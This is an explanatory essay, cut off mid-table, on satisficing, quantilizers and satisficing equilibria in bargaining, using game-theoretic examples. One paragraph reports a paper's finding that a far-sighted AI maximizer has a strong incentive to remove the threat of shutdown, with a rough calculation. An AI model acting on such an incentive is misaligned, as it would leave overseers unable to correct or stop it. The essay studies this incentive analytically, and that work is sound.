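# Satisficing and mild optimization in bargaining between agents

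## What does it mean to settle for good enough in a bargain?

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough and then ending the search, whereas maximizing means choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. Economists and psychologists first studied satisficing as a way for one person to cope with a choice too large to work out in full. In a bargain, satisficing also affects the other party, because whatever one party does not press for stays available to the other. A party that presses for less might therefore close more deals, or might just give money away. Satisficing is one form of what AI safety researchers call mild optimization, in which an agent is designed to pursue its goal with limited force.

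Suppose a dealer has offered 40 for a used bicycle, and a potential buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere for 60. These are the seller's and buyer's outside options, what each gets if bargaining fails. They determine each party's reservation value, the worst price that party would accept, so the seller needs at least 40 and the buyer will pay up to 60. The prices in between make up the bargaining zone. Its width, 20, is the surplus, the total gain from a deal over both outside options. At a price of 47, the seller gains 7 and the buyer gains 13. A different price in the zone would divide the surplus differently without changing its size, but all of it is lost if the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called an impasse.

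When a party stops haggling depends on both its reservation value and its aspiration, the outcome it counts as good enough. The aspiration may be much better for the party than its reservation value. If the seller is content with 46 and the buyer is content to pay 54, any price from 46 to 54 ends the haggling. If the seller holds out for 55 and the buyer refuses to go above 50, they part without a deal, though both would have been better off at 52.

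### Simon's satisficer

The theory starts with the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon criticised the idea of "economic man", who can rank every possible outcome, attach probabilities to them and compute which action does best. He saw no evidence that people make these calculations when a choice is at all complex, and asked what rational behaviour would look like given the information and computing power that organisms actually have.

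Simon's main simplification was to give the pay-off only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon noted that a psychologist would set this boundary at the seller's aspiration level, while an economist would set it at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling. These are the aspiration and the reservation value in the bicycle sale, and much confusion about "satisficing" negotiators comes from treating them as the same thing.

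If the pay-off has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, the search can stop at the first satisfactory option. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions in chess. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and finding the best would mean scoring every position. A player who looked only for a clearly won position had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

Simon raised the objection that a rational owner would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory. One reply is that the two offers may never be available at the same time. When offers come one at a time, the seller has to take or refuse each before seeing the next, and so needs an acceptance price. In his appendix, Simon derives the best acceptance price, which equals the sale price the seller can expect on average after refusing today's offer and continuing to choose well.

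Suppose the bicycle's owner gets one offer a day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60, and must take whatever comes on the last day. The last offer is worth 50 on average, so the owner should refuse anything under 50 the day before. Half of that day's offers exceed 50, and those average 55, so the owner can expect 52.5 on reaching that day. The owner should therefore refuse anything under 52.5 one day earlier, and anything under about 53.9 the day before that. Maximizing here means using a threshold, but calculating it requires the probabilities of offers on every remaining day, which Simon's seller does not have. That seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

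Aspirations therefore change, and Simon's rough principle was that they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An organism can also respond to failure by widening its search, and Simon called organisms that rely more on this response more persistent. A seller who cannot get 55 can either accept less or look for another buyer. The verb "satisfice" comes from Simon's 1956 sequel, which turned from the organism to its environment and concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize. "Bounded rationality", now the label for the whole approach, dates from 1957, according to the introduction that Competition Policy International printed with a reissue of the 1955 paper.

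Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) complained in *Satisficing Equilibria* that Simon's approach gives no guidance on where to set the aspiration. If it is too low, performance suffers, and if it is too high, no option is acceptable. It is hard to choose a sensible level without first finding the best attainable outcome, which satisficing was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is worse with several agents, since what satisfies one may depend on what satisfies another. They instead drop the aspiration and call an option satisficing when its benefits at least cover its costs. For a seller who gives up a bicycle worth 40, any price of 40 or more meets that test. The test therefore recovers the seller's reservation value, but it cannot replace an aspiration in determining how hard a party will press.

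### Four kinds of restraint

People use "settling for good enough" to mean at least four different things, and only some of them depart from the standard model of a rational agent. In that model, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and picks the action whose utility is highest on average.

In Simon's case, the seller has **a fixed threshold**. Suppose the seller counts every price of 50 or more as 1 and every lower price as 0. When the prices on offer are certain, accepting any price of 50 or more maximizes this two-step utility function, because all such prices tie. When payoffs are uncertain, an agent can accept a good enough offer without maximizing the function. Say one buyer offers 50 in cash and another offers a cheque for 60 that has a one-in-ten chance of bouncing. An agent that maximizes the two-step function must take the cash, which is certain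 to meet the threshold. An agent that asks only whether the average payoff reaches 50 may take either, since the cheque is worth 54 on average. The second agent maximizes neither the two-step function nor money. The first agent is still a maximizer, because although it gains nothing from a higher price, it will keep looking for ways to raise its confidence of meeting the threshold from 99% to 99.9%.

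A different rule is to accept anything within **a small margin** of the best available option, say 2. No utility function reproduces this rule if acceptable options count as ties. An agent choosing between 50 and 51.5 would accept either, and the same is true of 51.5 and 53, so all three must have the same utility. But an agent choosing between 50 and 53 would refuse 50. The rule also does little to help agents reach agreement, because they still bargain almost like maximizers. A seller who thinks 60 is attainable will hold out for 58, and a buyer with the same margin who thinks 40 is attainable will pay no more than 42.

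A **quantilizer** uses a utility function to rank the actions in a base distribution of ordinary actions, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. Jessica Taylor designed it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced it in *New paper* (2015). *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this approach as "optimizing less hard". A quantilizer is not an expected-utility maximizer under that utility function, because a maximizer has reason to randomize only between actions that tie exactly.

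**Satiable preferences** are preferences under which further gains soon add little or nothing. An agent with such preferences can still maximize expected utility. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to value extra resources less and less, recommends the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α sets how fast the curve flattens. Utility never exceeds 1, however large w grows. When a reader brought up quantilizers, Forethought replied that one difference is that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with expected-utility maximization.

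In the bicycle sale, w is the seller's gain over the outside option. If α is 0.2, half the surplus (a gain of 10) has a utility of 0.86, and the whole surplus has a utility of 0.98. A seller who could have half for certain would gamble on getting everything only if the chance of a breakdown were below about 12%. A seller whose utility is proportional to money would accept a chance of up to 50%. But when pressing for more has no downside, the satiable seller still presses for 60, whereas a Simon satisficer with an aspiration of 50 would stop once offered 50.

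Simon connected the first kind of restraint with the last in his second reply to the $25,000 objection, where he argued that a two-valued pay-off may be a fair approximation to a utility function that flattens sharply. The approximation is good above the threshold, but below it the two-valued pay-off gives no credit for coming close, which matters a lot once fighting is an option.

### Why would rational parties fight?

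Much of the concern about conflict involving advanced AI draws on a puzzle about war. Wars are costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, yet wars recur. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than that. In terms of the bicycle sale, war is the outside option, $30 is each side's reservation value, and the surplus is $40, the sum of the two war costs.

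More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let side A win a war with probability p, and let war cost A and B amounts a and b. Both sides then prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to fighting. This result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that the prize can be finely divided, and that both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse. The sides may still fail to agree if their estimates of the odds differ. If each is sure of winning a $100 prize in a war that would cost it $20, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. But this leaves unexplained why their estimates still differ when they could compare what they know.

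Fearon concluded that three things can stop rational parties from reaching the deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, so talking does not settle the disagreement. They may face a commitment problem, where a deal exists that both prefer but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. Or the stakes may be indivisible, such as which prince sits on the Spanish throne. Fearon found this last explanation the least convincing, since side payments, linked issues or a lottery can usually divide what looks indivisible. For example, Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lot. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

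Fearon called it plausible that two military staffs with the same facts might reach different forecasts because the problem is too complex for them. But he classed this as bounded rationality and deliberately left it out of his rationalist account. Simon's agents are boundedly rational, so they fall outside that account too.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) extend the puzzle to artificial general intelligences. They define costly conflict as an outcome that every agent involved likes less than some other possible outcome, and they argue that capability alone does not rule it out. They keep private information and commitment as causes. They leave out indivisible stakes because rational parties who fight over a holy site that nothing can compensate for are not wasting anything by their own standards. They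 add miscoordination, because agents that maximize expected utility by their own beliefs can still guess wrong about each other and make incompatible demands.

Suppose an agent would reveal its military strength, except that doing so would also expose a secret technology. It could offer to reveal both if the other side commits not to exploit the secret, and the two could then settle the dispute by a lottery that has the same odds as the war but causes no damage. Agents that can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available, so if private information still causes a fight, this kind of disclosure must not have been feasible.

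All of this assumes that the AI systems are expected-utility maximizers. The usual defence is that any other kind of agent would accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The assumption remains common in work on conflict between AI systems and people. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), for example, derives a strong incentive for a far-sighted agent to remove the threat of shutdown even when the chance of shutdown is only 1% per time step. In a rough calculation with a discount factor of 0.99 and the same reward at every step, the future is worth about 100 steps of reward to an agent that faces no risk of shutdown, and the 1% risk cuts that to about 50. By contrast, an agent that would have all it wanted after ten steps faces only about a 10% chance of falling short.

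### What changes without the maximizer?

For satiable preferences, the assumption still holds and only the numbers change. If both parties in the $100 dispute have Forethought's utility function with α at 0.02 per dollar, the gamble of war becomes much less attractive to them. Each would accept a little over $8 instead of fighting, whereas the risk-neutral party wanted $30. The bargaining zone widens from $40 to about $83. Fearon's three explanations still apply to these agents, but they have many more possible deals.

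A fixed threshold is less predictable because it can violate Fearon's condition on risk. Suppose each party counts $45 as enough and cares only about reaching it. An even split is certain to satisfy both. War leaves the winner with $80 and costs the loser $20, so each party has a one-half chance of being satisfied. Both therefore prefer peace, and neither gains from getting more than $45.

If both aspirations rise to $60, no split of $100 satisfies both parties. A party offered $50 can't reach its aspiration by accepting, but it has an even chance of reaching it by war. It therefore fights, even though neither side is hiding anything, no promise is in doubt, and the prize can be divided to the cent. Simon's sellers would avoid war by lowering their aspirations after a refusal or two. The persistent kind would look for another way to get $60, and the only other way in this game is war.

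## When do two modest demands leave room for a deal?

Aspirations of $60 each led to war because they add up to more than $100. The total also matters in bargains where nobody can fight. The simplest example is the Nash demand game. Two players know the size of a sum of money, the pie, and each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the result is an impasse.

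Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players make threats as well. As *Two-Person Cooperative Games with delta-Rationality* (2025) recounts the rules, each player first picks a threat, tells the other what it is, and has to carry it out if the demands turn out to be incompatible. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) uses a simpler version without threats, in which demands are whole numbers of at least 1 and both players get nothing if the demands clash. Take that version with a pie of 100, and suppose that each player demands its aspiration. Bargaining slack is what remains once both have it:

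slack = pie − first aspiration − second aspiration

Aspirations of 45 and 45 leave a slack of 10. Aspirations of 60 and 60 give a slack of −20, so both players get nothing, although both would have been better off with any split that gave each of them something.

When the outside options are worth something, the surplus replaces the pie, and each aspiration is measured as a gain over the outside option. In the bicycle sale, the seller who was content with 46 and the buyer who was content to pay 54 each wanted a gain of 6, so the surplus of 20 left a slack of 8. The seller who insisted on 55 and the buyer who would pay only 50 wanted gains of 15 and 10, so their slack was −5 and they made no deal.

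When slack is negative, a deal requires at least one player to settle for less. Stirling and Moon argued in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation* (2001) that negotiators usually have to consider lowering their standards to avoid an impasse, unless their interests are extremely compatible. For example, each player might require 60 but accept 50 if the other also needs 60. Two such players reach a deal, but only if each learns what the other needs before the demands become final.

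A maximizer's demand in this game depends on what it expects the other player to ask for. If it expects 45, it asks for 55, and if it expects 70, it asks for 30. Any two demands that add up to 100 therefore form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own demand. There are 99 of these equilibria, from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1. None leaves any slack, but the players may aim for different ones. If two maximizers each expect the other to settle for 40, both demand 60, as two stubborn satisficers do.

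Nash chose among the equilibria by blurring the line between compatible and incompatible demands, then letting the blur shrink. When two players value money alike, this picks out the even split. The economist Rasmusen also gets an even split, from a model in which bargainers choose how tough to be and toughness raises the risk of breakdown. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, so they have less reason to be tough.

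### What a maximizer accepts

Most haggling involves offers and refusals, and in that setting a maximizer does have an acceptance point. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who take turns proposing a division. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, explains that the other player must accept or reject each proposal. Acceptance ends the game, and after a rejection the player who refused makes the next proposal.

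Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9 per round, so that 100 in the next round is worth 90 now. Let V be what a proposer can expect to get. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth 0.9V now, so it accepts 0.9V or more and refuses anything less. The proposer offers exactly 0.9V and keeps the rest, so V = 100 − 0.9V. This gives V = 100/1.9, or about 52.6, and the responder accepts about 47.4. The players agree in the first round. This is the only outcome in which neither player relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out.

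The responder accepts any offer of 47.4 or more because that is what waiting is worth to it. This looks like satisficing, but the threshold changes with how much the players lose by waiting. At a discount factor of 0.5 the responder would accept 33.3, and at 0.99 it would hold out for 49.7. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount in each round of delay. If the first proposer loses less per round than the responder, it gets the whole pie, however small the difference.

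The responder might also accept slightly less than waiting is worth, say 2 less. If it does so only once, the proposer takes 54.6 and leaves 45.4, so the responder loses only 2. If it does so whenever it responds, and both players know this, the loss compounds. Expecting to settle for less later makes waiting worth less to the responder, which reduces the lowest offer it will accept now.

Let x be the ordinary maximizer's share when it proposes, y the lenient player's share when it proposes, and m the lenient player's margin. Then x = 100 − (0.9y − m) and y = 100 − 0.9x, so x = (10 + m)/0.19. With no margin, x is 52.6, as before. With a margin of 2, x is 63.2 and the lenient responder gets 36.8, so a margin of 2 reduces its share by more than 10. With a margin of 9, the lenient responder gets nothing. If both players have a margin of 2, the effects mostly cancel, and the proposer gets 53.7.

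A fixed aspiration doesn't unravel in this way. A responder that counts 45 as enough gets 45 from a proposer who knows this, only 2.4 less than a maximizer would get. At a discount factor of 0.5, a maximizer would accept 33.3, so the same aspiration gets the satisficer more than maximizing would. It works as a commitment if the satisficer never accepts less and the other player, a maximizer, knows this. The other player can't get more than 55 and would rather have it now than later, so it offers 45 immediately.

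A satisficer can therefore demand less or more than a maximizer, depending on whether its aspiration is below or above the value of waiting. Satisficing makes a deal more likely only when aspirations are modest, and satisficers can have high aspirations.

### Two quantilizers at the table

A quantilizer has no aspiration, and how hard it bargains depends on the base distribution of actions it treats as ordinary. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Jessica Taylor's formal definition. The definition uses a base distribution D, which gives each action a the probability D(a), and a utility function U that ranks the actions. For a fraction q between 0 and 1, the quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions whose total probability under D is q. It picks each of them with probability D(a)/q and never picks the others. (An action that straddles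 the cut-off gets whatever probability is left.) At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the distribution contains.

An agent can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution, ranking them, and picking one at random from the best 200 if q is 0.2. Sampling takes a lot of compute when q is tiny. Forethought regards how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

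In an illustrative case, two quantilizers with q = 0.2 play the demand game with a pie of 100. Each has a uniform base distribution over demands from 0 to 100 and ranks demands by expected money. Each keeps a fifth of the base, a range 20 wide. In a symmetric fixed point, both players draw from the same range, L to L + 20, and neither range changes when each player takes the other's into account.

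We can find L from one player's expected payoff at each demand x. A demand of up to 80 − L fits even against the other player's highest demand, so it yields x for certain. A higher demand fits with probability (100 − L − x)/20. The expected payoff rises with the demand up to 80 − L and then falls, because the growing risk of a clash outweighs the larger gain. The best fifth of the base is therefore the range around this peak whose two ends have the same expected payoff. The lower end yields L for certain, while the upper end yields L + 20 with probability (80 − 2L)/20. Equating these expected payoffs gives L² − 10L − 800 = 0, so L = 5 + √825, or about 33.7.

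Each quantilizer therefore demands between 33.7 and 53.7, and 43.7 on average. The average slack is 100 − 87.4, or about 12.6. The demands clash when they add up to more than 100, which happens about 7% of the time. The average slack counts these clashes as negative, and in the deals that close, an average of about 13.7 goes unclaimed. After losses from clashes and unclaimed amounts, each player receives 40.2 on average.

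The same calculation works for other values of q:

| q | Range of demands | Average slack | Clashes | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the base) | 0 to 100 | 0 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.3 to 68.3 | 13.4 | 27% | 28.3 |
| 0.2 | 33.7 to 53.7 | 12.6 | 7% | 40.2 |
| 0.1 | 41.0 to 51.0 | 8.0 | 2% | 45.0 |

In this game, optimizing less hard leads to more impasses. A uniform base contains many absurd demands, and a quantilizer with a high q keeps many of them. If the uniform base instead covered only ordinary demands, from 30 to 50, two quantilizers with q = 0.2 would each ask for between 46 and 50 and never clash. A quantilizer's modesty comes from its base distribution, and MIRI likewise warned that the method depends strongly on how designers specify this distribution.

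### What the quantilizer's guarantee covers

Taylor designed quantilizers to limit harms that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose any given action as the base distribution is. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm from a quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times the expected harm from a choice drawn from the base distribution. This factor is 10 at q = 0.1 and 5 at q = 0.2. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

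The proof measures harm the same way for both choices, so it assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. In a bargain, the harm can also depend on how the other side responds to whoever is acting. Suppose that a fifth of ordinary sellers open with a hard demand and lose the customer for good 1% of the time, while the others never lose one. The average loss rate is 0.2%. A quantilizer that always opens with a hard demand loses 1% of its customers, which is five times the average and the most the bound allows. But if customers learn what to expect from this seller and start walking out on it 10% of the time, its loss rate is 50 times that of ordinary sellers, whom customers still treat as before.

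Quantilizing each offer separately becomes riskier as the number of rounds grows. At q = 0.2, an agent can make a particular sequence of two offers 25 times as likely as in the base distribution, and a sequence of ten nearly ten million times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when ten hard offers in a row convince a supplier that the buyer is not serious. The agent can limit the increase to a factor of 5 by ranking complete negotiation plans and drawing one from the best fifth, provided the supplier responds to offers by a fixed rule. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's results, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

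Carey identified the further condition that the effects missing from the utility function must not be too beneficial. Suppose four-fifths of ordinary demands are modest and earn goodwill worth 5, while the other fifth are hard and lose goodwill worth 20. Ordinary negotiators break even on goodwill on average. A quantilizer that ranks demands by money alone picks only the hard ones and loses goodwill worth 20 every time. Carey showed that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefit grows, and disappears if that benefit has no upper limit.

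In Carey's experiments, quantilizers imitated the best human demonstrations of three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, they did better than agents trained to maximize a flawed reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task with q = 0.01. None of the tasks included another party who could adapt.

### Satisficing equilibrium

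*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) develops a theory of games between agents that don't fully optimize. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player chooses one of its top k actions given what the others do, meaning that it would strictly prefer fewer than k other actions. The value of k can differ between players. If k is 1 for everyone, this is a Nash equilibrium without randomization. If k is 2 for everyone, each player makes its best or second-best reply.

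In the demand game with whole-number demands from 1 to 99, the best reply to a demand of 45 is 55, the second best is 54, and 45 ranks 11th. In general, the rank of a demand that fits is one plus the slack, the amount left unclaimed. Two players with the same k are therefore in equilibrium at any pair of demands that leaves a slack of k − 1 or less, so 45 and 45 is an equilibrium if k is at least 11.

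Some pairs of clashing demands are also equilibria, and they are the most extreme ones. Against a demand of 60, 40 different replies earn something, so answering with 60 ranks 41st. Against a demand of 95, only five replies earn anything, so answering with 95 ranks sixth. At k = 11, 95 against 95 is therefore an equilibrium, but 60 against 60 is not. Even at k = 2, the equilibria include 99 against 99, along with the 99 pairs that add up to 100 and the 98 that add up to 99. These are only about 2% of all possible pairs, so the theory rules out most outcomes, but it doesn't predict who gets what because the remaining pairs range from one extreme division to the other.

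Pradelski and Tarbush's main results address the lack of equilibria in many games. Only about 63% of games have a Nash equilibrium without randomization, whereas nearly all games with many players have a satisficing equilibrium in which one player makes its second-best reply or better and everyone else makes their best. The demand game, however, has too many equilibria, and raising k adds more. The theory does explain how slack can persist. If both players announce 45 and each has a k of 11 or more, neither wants to reconsider, and neither needs to know anything about the other's preferences or reasoning.

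Some evidence comes from a related game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each receives the amount requested, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other. The best reply is to ask for one shekel less than the other player, or for 20 if the other asks for 11, so no pair of requests is stable when both players optimize. With k = 2, the stable pairs are 20 with 20 and 20 with 19. In an experiment by Arad and Rubinstein (2012), people tended to request high amounts, which fits values of k up to 4. Pradelski and Tarbush say that a proper test of the theory would need a new experiment.

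A top-k player is not a satisficer in Simon's sense. If the other side asks for only 20, a player with a k of 11 wants at least 70, while a player with an aspiration of 45 still accepts 45. In the demand game, the top-k rule means accepting anything within k − 1 of the best available payoff, which is the small-margin rule. The two rules can differ in other games. In the shekel game, stability within a margin of money requires a margin of at least 8, and for margins below 18 it predicts low requests, the opposite of what people did.

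### Who gets the leftover?

Positive slack is wasted only if the rules prevent anyone from collecting it. If two departments apply separately for money from a fund of 100 that lapses at the end of the year, and each asks for 45, the remaining 10 is lost. This can't happen in the bicycle sale, because any price the parties agree on divides the whole surplus between them. When the seller would be happy to get 46 and the buyer would be happy to pay 54, the slack of 8 goes to whoever is luckier or presses harder. The buyer gets all 8 if the seller opens by asking for 46, and the seller gets it if the buyer opens by offering 54. So when two satisficers open with their aspirations, speaking second is an advantage, whereas in Rubinstein's game going first is.

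A rule for sharing the leftover can prevent the waste. In a model by the economist Dutta, players whose demands fit receive what they asked for plus half of whatever remains. If they are dividing 100 units, players who demand 30 and 50 receive 40 and 60. Asking for one unit less then reduces a player's share by only half a unit. Maximizers who know each other's demands still claim the full amount between them, because a player who asks for one more of the remaining units gains half a unit.

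The sharing rule divides the 13.7 that the two quantilizers with q = 0.2 would otherwise leave behind. If they also rank demands with the rule in mind, the range of demands they choose from shifts down slightly, to between 32.0 and 52.0, and clashes fall from about 7% to 2%. Each player's average payoff rises from 40.2 to 49.0, partly because some deals that would otherwise have failed now succeed.

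When the same players meet again, an unclaimed sum can also lead them to raise their demands. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, the players see each other's demands after every round, and a player who sees that the other took only a small portion may ask for more next time. Simon's satisficers would do the same, since easy success raises their aspirations. If two players each demand 45 and then each add half of the leftover 10, they both get 50 in the next round. If each adds the full 10, they both demand 55 and get nothing.

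## How many deals does bluffing destroy, and would satisficers save them?

In the demand game, both players know how much there is to divide, but real bargainers rarely do. The bicycle seller doesn't know that the buyer would pay up to 60, and the buyer has no reason to mention it, so each side has to guess the surplus. Each can also bluff by bargaining as if its reservation value, or limit, were less generous than it is. A successful bluff gets a better price, but two bluffs together can hide the bargaining zone.

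The standard model of this problem is a sealed-bid game that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. A buyer values an item at v, and giving it up costs the seller c. Both numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and each party knows only its own. The buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is an impasse and neither gains anything. More recently, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models play a version with several rounds in *Used Car Salesbots?*.

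### The best bluff

A buyer who bids less than v pays less if there is a deal but makes fewer deals. To find the best compromise, suppose that the seller's asks rise in a straight line with cost, starting from a lowest ask L. From the buyer's side, asks then fall evenly over a range that begins at L. A bid of b beats the asks between L and b, which average (L + b)/2, so the average price in a deal is (3b + L)/4. The chance of a deal is proportional to b − L. The buyer should therefore choose b to maximize

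(b − L) × (v − (3b + L)/4)

which gives b = 2v/3 + L/3. By the same reasoning, a seller who faces bids that fall evenly below a highest bid H should ask 2c/3 + H/3.

The two rules have to fit each other. The lowest ask comes from a seller with no costs, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. Solving these gives L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the equilibrium is

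bid = 2v/3 + 1/12, ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid covers the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. If 1 stands for $100, a buyer who would pay $80 bids $61.67, and a seller who needs $60 asks $65. They make no deal, although any price between $60 and $80 would have suited both.

A worthwhile deal exists whenever v exceeds c, which happens half the time. Maximizers who play this equilibrium trade with probability 9/32, or about 28%, so bluffing destroys 7/16, or about 44%, of the worthwhile deals. It destroys only 16% of the gains from trade, because the lost deals are the least valuable ones. They would have been worth about 0.12 on average, against 0.5 for the deals that go through.

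This is the only equilibrium in which both sides bid along straight lines, but there are many others. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of them, whose efficiency ranges from the best attainable down to zero. In the least efficient equilibrium, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1. Nobody trades, and neither side can do better by changing only its own bid or ask. In a more efficient one, everyone treats 1/2 as the only possible price. Buyers who value the item at more than 1/2 bid 1/2, sellers with costs below 1/2 ask 1/2, and everyone else stays out. Buyers and sellers then trade a quarter of the time and capture 75% of the available gains, compared with 84% in the linear equilibrium.

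### Why better rules would not save every deal

Replacing sealed bids with another procedure cannot fully solve the problem for maximizers, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their theorem, which is that no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade if it must be incentive-compatible, individually rational and budget-balanced. Incentive-compatible means that neither party gains by misreporting its limit. Individually rational means that taking part is voluntary, so nobody expects to lose by it. Budget-balanced means that no outsider puts in money.

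The theorem applies when the two limits vary independently over continuous ranges that overlap. If everyone knew that the buyer's value was above 50 and the seller's cost below 50, a fixed price of 50 would close every deal.

The uniform game shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a procedure got every worthwhile trade from maximizers. A buyer with a value of 0.60 would then trade 60% of the time, because 60% of sellers have lower costs. A buyer with a value of 0.61 could act like the 0.60 buyer, trade just as often at the same prices, and gain 0.01 more per deal, or 0.006 more on average. To stop the 0.61 buyer from bluffing, the procedure must leave it at least that much better off than the 0.60 buyer.

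Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers can bluff in the same way, so they also need 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3 per meeting, but trade creates an average of only 1/6, counting meetings with no worthwhile deal as zero. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how close to full efficiency a self-financing, voluntary procedure can get. Possajennikov and Saran (2023) note in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* that the linear equilibrium already reaches this maximum in the uniform game. As long as the players are maximizers, no change of rules would recover any of the missing 16% on average.

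The argument depends on the buyer with 0.61 posing as a buyer with 0.60 when it can, which a different kind of agent might not do.

### Truthful traders

In the extreme case, a satisficer's aspiration equals its reservation value, so it bids or asks exactly its limit. Two such traders make every worthwhile deal and split each surplus evenly, since the price is halfway between their limits. The surplus averages 1/6 per meeting, so each gains an average of 1/12, or about 0.083.

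Despite bluffing, two maximizers still reach a deal in 9/32 of their meetings, and those deals are worth 1/2 on average. Their combined gain therefore averages 9/64 per meeting, or about 0.070 each. Both would do better if both were truthful.

Now suppose a truthful buyer meets a seller who knows the buyer is truthful and chooses the most profitable ask. Truthful bids go up to 1 instead of 3/4, so the seller's rule, 2c/3 + H/3, becomes (1 + 2c)/3, and every ask rises by 1/12. The buyer's value exceeds the ask with probability 2(1 − c)/3, which averages 1/3 over all sellers. When they trade, the seller gains (1 − c)/2 on average and the buyer (1 − c)/6. Multiplying by the chance of a deal gives (1 − c)²/3 for the seller and (1 − c)²/9 for the buyer. Since (1 − c)² averages 1/3, the seller gains an average of 1/9 per meeting and the buyer 1/27.

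| Pairing | Chance of trade | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Share of available gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two maximizers | 28% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
| Truthful buyer, maximizing seller | 33% | 0.037 | 0.111 | 89% |
| Two truthful traders | 50% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |

Replacing one maximizer with a truthful trader saves some deals and raises the total gain. But the truthful trader's gain falls by almost half, while the remaining maximizer's gain rises by more than the total does.

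The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by bluffing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had bluffed. Against a truthful buyer, a seller gets 0.083 by being truthful and 0.111 by maximizing. Against a maximizing seller, a buyer gets 0.037 by being truthful and 0.070 by maximizing. The dilemma remains even if the seller can't recognize a truthful buyer. A seller who sticks to its usual equilibrium ask (or asks its cost, if that is higher) gets about 0.107 against a truthful buyer, who gets 0.052.

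Even in a mixed population, where nobody knows who is truthful, the presence of truthful traders might not lead to more deals. Possajennikov and Saran distinguish two effects of adding them. The direct effect is that truthful traders never miss a worthwhile deal with each other. The indirect effect is that everyone else has more reason to bluff, because a tougher bid loses fewer deals against truthful opponents and improves the price in the deals that remain.

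In Possajennikov and Saran's example, the seller's cost is either 10 or 70, and the buyer's value is either 30 or 90. Because each side has only two possible limits, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, and maximizers have an equilibrium that closes every worthwhile deal. The low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both write 30, while the high-cost seller and the high-value buyer both write 70. But the low-value buyer gains nothing by paying 30, and bids that much only because no lower bid would be accepted. Once some sellers truthfully ask 10, this buyer is better off bidding less than 30 and hoping to meet one of them. Possajennikov and Saran prove that any share of truthful traders, however small, removes the fully efficient equilibrium in this example.

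### Satisficers with a margin

Most satisficers want a margin above their bare limit, which also gives them some protection against maximizers. Suppose each side counts a gain of m as enough, so the buyer bids v − m and the seller asks c + m. They trade when the surplus, v − c, is at least 2m, meaning the bargaining slack is not negative. The midpoint rule divides any slack evenly.

At m = 1/8, two satisficers need a surplus of at least 1/4, exactly as two maximizers do. They make the same deals, lose the same deals and gain the same 0.070 each on average. Smaller margins save some of the deals that maximizers lose, while larger ones lose even more:

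| Margin on each side | Surplus needed | Worthwhile deals made | Average gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.083 |
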